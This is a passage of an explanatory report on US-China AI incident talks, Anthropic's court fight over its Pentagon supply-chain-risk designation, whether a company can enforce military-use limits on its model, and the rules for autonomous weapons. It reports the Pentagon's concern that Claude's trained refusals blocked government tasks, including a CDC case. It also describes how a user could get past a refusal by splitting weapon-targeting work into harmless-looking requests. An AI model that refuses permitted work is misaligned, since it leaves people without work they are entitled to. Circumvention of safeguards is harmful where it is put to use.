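In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes official statements in which the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify what would count as an incident or what information each side would share, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

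The two governments were still setting up the channel in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that month that the dialogue had begun and that they were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as under development.

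Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mostly with computer incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's systems or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

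A channel between the governments could help in cases like Payne's accidents, where a rival sees the attack but not the mistake behind it. But a government planning a real attack would also claim that the first shot was an accident, so the message would need evidence, such as a visible order for other drones to withdraw. The other side also has to answer the call, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart. Even if both sides talked, the call would come too late to stop drones that could escalate in two minutes, though it might still keep the governments from treating the result as the start of a nuclear war.

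## May a company refuse military uses of its model?

An American company can decline to sell its AI model to the armed forces, and the armed forces can decline to buy a model that comes with conditions. Anthropic and the Pentagon mostly accept this, but they have fought in court over whether the government may also stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in military work. Two federal courts gave different answers within a month of each other.

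### From a contract to a blacklist

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early facts, which are largely undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's version, Claude Gov, had looser rules than the commercial one and could support work such as offensive cyber operations. But its usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of autonomous weapons.

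That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from December to March. During these negotiations, Hegseth's January memo made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts.

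A military operation added to the distrust. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's part in the operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Michael said an Anthropic executive had talked with another supplier and questioned the use of Claude. He did not cite anything Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

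On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a term normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger and as essential to national security.

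Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations, under two laws, are dated 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and used it in the Iran war in the meantime. By September, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It was due to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

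### Why two statutes gave two results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The challenge under the older law went to Judge Lin, along with the challenges to Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one.

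The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | 2018 act, section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
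| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin held that the older law targets covert acts such as hidden malicious code, so a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, such as ending the contract.

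In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so deliberately manipulates how the model works. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the other law.

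Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a statutory list takes its meaning from the items before it. Under that rule, a sign that bans "knives, guns and other items" from a courtroom doesn't ban handkerchiefs. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should therefore mean something hostile or deceptive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

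Her reading has the advantage of making the word "maliciously" necessary. If any deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention malicious changes separately. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law, which suggests that it wanted the law to apply more broadly. But the majority's reading is very broad. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or one that sends out ordinary updates.

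The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording of the statutes doesn't explain. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Judge Lin thought the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that the formal determination of 3 March reached it only on 19 March. The D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterwards was enough, given the urgency.

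These orders had separate records, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they concern the same officials in the same week. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of both "sanctimonious rhetoric" and an attempt to "seize veto power" over operations, so each court could quote it in support of its finding.

### Has the full court decided?

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December, so the ban on using Claude in Pentagon work remains in force. It doesn't cover the rest of the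 federal government.

Courts rarely grant requests for rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California also help Anthropic.

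Seventeen former national-security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, filed a brief in support. According to MeriTalk, they argued that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons later. They also warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might put it on a blacklist. The officials served under presidents of both parties. Their procurement experience gives some weight to their account of how such a decision normally proceeds, but it gives them less authority on what the word "manipulate" means.

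### The company's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerns reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He said he based this judgment on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

A manufacturer often knows things about its product that a customer doesn't. If an aircraft maker says a wing will fail above a certain speed, an air force would be foolish to treat the warning as interference in its tactics. Language models fail in stranger ways than wings do, as the robot tests showed.

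The comparison is weaker on evidence. The aircraft maker can show the air force a broken wing, but Anthropic has published no test of Claude choosing targets for a weapon and lacks the military hardware to run a realistic one. The reliability argument is also temporary, because a later model might pass all of the Pentagon's tests. Anthropic would then need a different reason to refuse.

The company argues that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that, in Amodei's words, "existing law was not written to address". Once software can do the analysts' work, a promise to do only what is lawful permits more surveillance, even if the law hasn't changed. This argument doesn't depend on the model making mistakes, so better models make it stronger.

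For weapons, too, "all lawful uses" means whatever the law allows on the day of use, as the government's lawyers interpret it. A company that accepts the phrase agrees in advance to rules that a future administration may loosen.

### The government's case

The government can reply that voters never chose Amodei. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the United States fights, and they answer to Congress, the courts and the electorate. The appeals court majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). People who like Anthropic's two exceptions might feel differently about a company whose owner refused to help defend an ally.

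A similar case arose in September 2022, when Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he feared a major escalation. Whether or not he was right, a private citizen had made a wartime decision that usually belongs to governments.

A rule written into a contract beforehand is less disruptive than a refusal during an attack, since commanders can plan around it. But the Pentagon says Anthropic's rules would not have been fixed in advance. According to Michael, the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with a missile ten minutes away would reasonably see it as asking a company for permission to defend himself.

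The Pentagon also fears that Claude could stop working at a bad moment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. The court noted that Claude's restrictions had already blocked some tasks for government users. In one known case, the user was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusing a health agency's question is much less serious than failing in battle, but in both cases the model's restrictions would be blocking a
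 task the government needs done.

At the hearing in May, both judges in the eventual majority stressed how unpredictable these models are, and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability also supports part of Anthropic's case, because a model that might unexpectedly refuse an order might also unexpectedly pick the wrong target. The concern applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

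These arguments give the Pentagon a very good reason to buy from someone else. Judge Lin agreed that it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The arguments are less persuasive as reasons to restrict other companies. The best reason to restrict them is that Claude could end up inside a contractor's product without the Pentagon noticing. If a drone's navigation software calls on Claude in flight, for example, a refusal could bring down the drone. But the ban also applies when the drone maker's programmers merely use Claude to help write the software, even though they would see a refusal on their screens and could write that part themselves.

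Michael made the broader argument on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and weapons developers are the Pentagon's supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the remarks. Other accounts of the dispute differ. RedState, which is not hostile to the administration, reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development, and Judge Lin found that only two restrictions remained in dispute. Michael may have had earlier or commercial terms in mind. He also said the appeals court had "confirmed" the risk, but it had ruled that the Pentagon had enough support for its own conclusion. That standard is easier to meet, because judges give the executive considerable deference on national security.

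### What the other companies accept

One company's refusal does little if another will do the work. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Maven, but other companies took over and the project grew. Hegseth made the same point in February 2026, when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

Suppose the Pentagon has four possible suppliers and each has a 70% chance of holding out against a demand. If they decide independently, all four will hold out only 24% of the time. In practice they watch each other, so a supplier has a reason to give in if a rival loses its military business and a reason to resist if a rival wins in court.

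OpenAI says it has kept limits much like Anthropic's. In its national security principles of 8 July 2026, it says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for "high-stakes automated decisions" or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, which would bind its competitors too.

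The Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI but blacklisted Anthropic for similar ones, and the contract language that OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests why. It allowed all lawful purposes and said the model would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy *requires human control*. Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Under that clause, the government would set the limit and could change it by rewriting its policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a fixed limit. The July principles are worded more strictly than the February clause, but a company's summary of its contracts binds nobody unless the contracts contain the same words.

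In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the protections OpenAI had announced "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, which is a reason to discount his criticism somewhat, but the two clauses do differ.

Google and xAI seem to have asked for less. In 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Press reports in April 2026 described a classified agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included a statement that the models were not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight", but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. In February, xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses for classified work. If these reports are right, Anthropic has a fixed ban, OpenAI's February clause has a ban tied to government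 policy, Google has a statement of intent, and xAI has no special limit.

Refusing is also easier for some companies than for others. A start-up with one large customer could not take the stand Anthropic took and survive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion afterwards.

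### What can a company enforce on a classified network?

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, and outsiders can't see what happens on it. Once a model runs there, a company's ability to enforce its limits on use depends on technical details that were mostly absent from the public argument.

| Means | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Lets the company sue or stop supplying new models after a breach | The company probably won't learn of the breach |
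| Usage policy | Spells out forbidden uses, and binds the customer if the contract includes it | The same |
| Trained refusal | Blocks some requests without any link to the company | The model sees the request but not how people will use the answer |
| Cloud-only delivery | Keeps the model on central servers, where an operator can log its use or shut it off | Fails if the customer runs the servers and keeps the logs |

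Judge Lin called Anthropic's two restrictions "a purely contractual limit". The company couldn't read the military's prompts. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the scoring system couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to guide an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from news reports.

Michael claimed in his March assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence before Judge Lin was that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military had it. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government later abandoned the claim about tampering after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's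 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply new versions.

The last of the four means is to build refusals into the model before delivery. Only these refusals stay with the model wherever it is used, which is why they worry the Pentagon. They are also imprecise. Suppose officers send a model 100,000 requests, 10 of which break the contract. If the model refuses 90% of the forbidden requests and 0.1% of the permitted ones, it will block nine forbidden requests and about 100 permitted ones. An operation that needs 50 permitted answers would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrong refusal. The Pentagon could find many of the wrong refusals in testing and ask for a fix, but testing can't cover every situation that arises in a war.

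Trained refusals are also weak protection against a determined user. A request to "find every vehicle in this image and give its coordinates" could come from a mapmaker or from the software of an armed drone, and the model would receive the same words and picture from both. A user could get around a ban on autonomous weapons just by dividing the work into harmless-looking requests like this one and having ordinary software pass the coordinates to the weapon.

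Supplying a model only through the cloud restricts its use in weapons more than its use in surveillance. When OpenAI announced its agreement in February, it said it would supply models only through the cloud and would not put them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. A drone that relies on a distant server loses access to the model when an enemy jams its link, so it is poorly suited to full autonomy. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets before launch and load them into drones that need no further contact. Mass surveillance is even easier to run from the cloud, because the recordings are probably already on a server.

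Who operates the cloud matters as much as where the model runs. If the developer operates it and has staff with security clearances, they can watch for forbidden uses and switch the model off. If a government contractor operates it on the military's behalf, the developer may see as little of the model's use as Anthropic did.

If a company can't enforce a limit on military uses of its model, the limit poses little danger to a military operation but also gives the public little protection. A company with a working off switch could enforce its limit, but it would be much closer to the kind of supplier the Pentagon says it fears.

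Inspection might avoid some of this conflict. An official with the right clearance who reports to Congress or to an inspector general could check the usage logs against the contract, using the risk scores that Claude Gov already recorded to decide where to look. The official could not stop an operation, so commanders could rely on the model. Someone outside the chain of command would still learn of a breach, but only after it happened, in time to end a surveillance programme but not to prevent deaths from an autonomous weapon.

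## What do the rules on autonomous weapons require?

A company that accepts "all lawful uses" of its model leaves the limits on autonomous weapons to governments, which have written few rules that name these weapons. No treaty bans them, though the general law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to other weapons. The United States also has a directive on them, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In late 2026, Congress and a UN conference in Geneva were both working on firmer rules.

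### Three duties in every attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of treaties and custom that limit how armies fight. An attacker's three main duties are distinction, proportionality and precaution. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the three duties as binding, though it disputes some details.

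Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, not civilians or their property. Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. The protocol gives no percentage for how much doubt is too much, so an engineer has to set the confidence score at which a drone attacks without legal guidance on the number.

How hard this duty is for a machine depends on the target. A drone that homes in on air-defence radars has a fairly easy task, because few civilians own such radars. People are much harder to classify, partly because their legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who raises his hands in surrender or lies badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, but a camera may recognise his uniform and miss the surrender. A farmer who helps to fire a mortar becomes a lawful target for as long as he takes part.

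The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help assess the expected harm by estimating how many people are near a target, but the military advantage depends on the battle plan. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching it and none once the column has crossed. A drone whose only information comes from its camera can't distinguish these two situations.

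Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the commander makes this comparison before launch. For example, he could allow attacks only on tanks at least 300 metres from any house. This is a reasonable way to comply if the battle goes roughly as he expected, but less so the longer the weapon operates without him.

Precaution means taking every feasible step to verify a target and reduce harm to civilians, and calling off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Nobody can call off a drone that has lost its link. Artillery shells are lawful even though they can't be called back either, but a shell lands within a minute or two on a place that somebody chose, whereas a drone may search for hours.

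The search time matters because a longer search gives the software more chances to make a mistake. Let *r* be the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour that the software would mistake for a tank. The probability that a drone searching *A* square kilometres for *t* hours meets at least one is about 1 − *e*^(−*rAt*). If *r* is 0.01, a drone searching two square kilometres for ten minutes has a 0.3% chance of meeting one. If it searches 200 square kilometres for ten hours, it will probably meet about twenty. With the same software, the first search might well satisfy the duty of precaution, but the second almost certainly wouldn't.

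For this reason, the law mostly judges how people use a weapon. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, but most autonomous weapons would pass that test somewhere, such as at sea or in an empty desert. The protocol requires its parties to check for themselves whether each new weapon is lawful. Only a limited number of governments are known to do so systematically, and few of those publish the results.

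The duties also fall on people, since a court can't punish a drone. A commander who launches a drone knowing that it will hit civilians commits a war crime. If a drone hits civilians because of an unforeseen fault, the commander's country may owe compensation, but there may be no one to convict.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 turns some of these general duties into engineering requirements. The White House's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update it. It is unclear whether officials met that deadline, so the procedure described here is from the 2023 version.

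That version requires developers to test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Its controls must make clear what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Such controls could have helped the crew whose Patriot fired on an American Hornet because they didn't realise what its automatic mode would do.

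Senior officials then review the weapon twice. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before troops can use it, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one.

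Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden attack. The second exemption makes sense because nobody has time to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles. But it would probably cover the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review only if the changes are substantial, such as new algorithms or a new kind of target. The people who decide what counts as substantial will matter more as updates become more frequent. If a drone's software gets a small update every month, the drone could be very different after two years without any update having triggered a review.

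### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase has never had a clear definition. American officials have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right amount of judgment differs between weapons. An officer planning to bomb a building can usually study the target, but a rule requiring sailors under missile attack to do the same might get them killed.

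Critics want a firmer standard, and many prefer "meaningful human control". That phrase is also imprecise, but it suggests that someone can still affect the attack after launch, whereas a commander can exercise judgment once, by deciding where and when to launch.

The dispute matters most in cases such as an officer sending 500 drones to destroy any armoured vehicle they find inside a ten-kilometre square, then losing contact with them. The officer made a judgment about the enemy, the area and the weapon. Whether it was enough depends on what he knew about the people living in the square and how often the drones mistake a tractor for a tank. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes a similar point in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). He thinks human control, under either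 name, requires a thorough understanding of the conditions in which a system works, which comes from testing and training. If he is right, even a senior officer who launches a weapon without that understanding exercises very little judgment.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon has promised more than the directive requires. In 2021 it adopted six tenets of "responsible AI", which cover oversight, testing, trained staff and monitoring systems in use, among other things. A year later it set out 64 tasks for putting them into practice. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of the Pentagon's progress.

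The auditors surveyed ten officials who were building ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by the public broadcaster NPR, gives their answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in using the project in the field? | 6 of 10 had |
| Did the project's requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 of 10 said they did not |
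| Will anyone monitor the project continuously once it is in use? | 3 of 10 didn't know |

A careful team ought to find risks, so the first answer is less alarming than it looks. The teams that had identified none may deserve more attention, unless their projects were too new to test. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, said some projects were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least the first steps towards following the tenets.

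The third answer is harder to excuse because a model's error rate can change when the weather or the enemy changes. A team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the model can't count on learning that this has happened. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, must at least report certain crashes.

The survey shows that the problem exists, but ten projects are too few to show how common it is. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

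The staffing figures don't have this weakness. The division responsible for the tenets was allowed ten employees but had three in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts told the auditors that closer cooperation could have eased problems they had during the gap. The council still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

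Military Times reports that the Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage, though officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Ignoring the tenets does not break any law, and Czyz notes that they are ultimately just a memo.

The meaning of "responsible" has also expanded from testing and monitoring to include removing a supplier's restrictions. According to GAO, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy clarified that responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On 21 September, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were concerned the Pentagon was putting AI adoption ahead of AI governance.

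### What the Senate committee would put into law

Reed and Coons had already drafted rules that would be harder to ignore. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of their text into its version of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the yearly law that sets military policy, and the Republican majority accepted it. The text keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment but adds specific requirements:

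| Requirement | Problem it could reduce | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon and stop it | Attacks that continue after someone has noticed a mistake | Jamming can cut the link |
| A fail-safe lets a person take manual control | Faulty software | The person may have only seconds |
| The system keeps records of its target data and logic | Disputes about why a strike happened, as at the Minab school | A neural network's "logic" is hard to put into a record |
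| Testing covers realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts | Camouflage and decoys | Good tests are slow and expensive |
| A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Rare faults that no single unit sees twice | Units may not report their own mistakes |

The repository could be the most useful of these. Airlines learned a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than crashes and which witnesses survive to describe. If a drone locks on to an ambulance and the operator stops it in time, the unit involved may consider it a lucky escape, but ten such reports from different units would reveal a fault in the software.

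The text would also write the directive's review procedure into law, so that a future defence secretary couldn't abolish it alone. It contains a nuclear clause, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from other Democrats. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's independent test office would do the testing, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so Congress would also have to provide money.

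None of this was law by mid-November. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved its own version on 4 June. The House and Senate have to agree on one text, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes those negotiations as under way. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing the act as unfinished business for Congress and called the act's future "uncertain and politically complicated".

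The elections of 3 November may help the Senate text. Democrats won both chambers and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, when Reed is in line to chair Senate Armed Services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before then, the bill dies and the next Congress has to start again, with Reed, who helped write the Senate text, probably chairing the committee. A Republican president would still have to sign any bill that passed.

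### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

An American law would bind only American forces. The main effort to write international rules is taking place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, and its best-known success is a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

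American and Russian objections had already weakened a report by the convention's expert group in September. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that a majority supported the draft but the two countries had proposed late changes and deletions. According to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine, the edits removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

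In October, supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement on autonomous weapons. The resolution isn't binding, but the vote showed how isolated the opponents were.

The convention's review conference met the following month. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened during the week. A clear majority first backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected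 to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The final text gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. No earlier conference had agreed to produce an instrument, but Russia or the United States could block a binding version in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

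### Who wants what

The United States argues that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons, so countries need guidelines rather than a treaty. Le Poidevin reports that the American position hardened during 2026 and that American diplomats formally asked at least six governments for support. India and Turkey take a similar view. At the November conference, American delegates said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that same week, but the delegates would not commit to binding rules.

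Russia went further and blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Delegates heard that its diplomats had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, cites diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans, by contrast, had looked for a compromise.

Other countries with large arms industries could let Russia take the blame. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also describes European and NATO states as supporting or open to a new protocol. China also expressed support for a protocol or openness to one. It may give up little by doing so, because in earlier talks it proposed banning only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started,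 and hardly any army would want such weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay puts civilians at risk. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments can agree a treaty in fifteen months, RBC-Ukraine reported.

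The American argument is partly right, because every duty described above already applies to autonomous weapons, and a country willing to ignore those duties might ignore a treaty as well. But general duties leave the details to each army. Countries set speed limits even though drivers already have a duty to take care, because a number is easier to follow and enforce. The law of armed conflict sets no numerical limit on how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover.

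Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and write one without the objectors, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries spoke in favor of binding negotiations at the conference, which would be a large group to start with. The two earlier treaties made the weapons disreputable and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. They would also have a strong reason to want drones that work under jamming.

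### Which weapons would a treaty ban?

Most proposals divide autonomous weapons into those that a treaty would prohibit and those that it would only regulate. The Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow others within limits, such as a maximum area and duration. The president of the November conference described the division differently, saying that the experts will clarify which weapons existing law already allows countries to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

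The two versions could lead to very different treaties:

| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | Treaty that only restates existing law |
|---|---|---|
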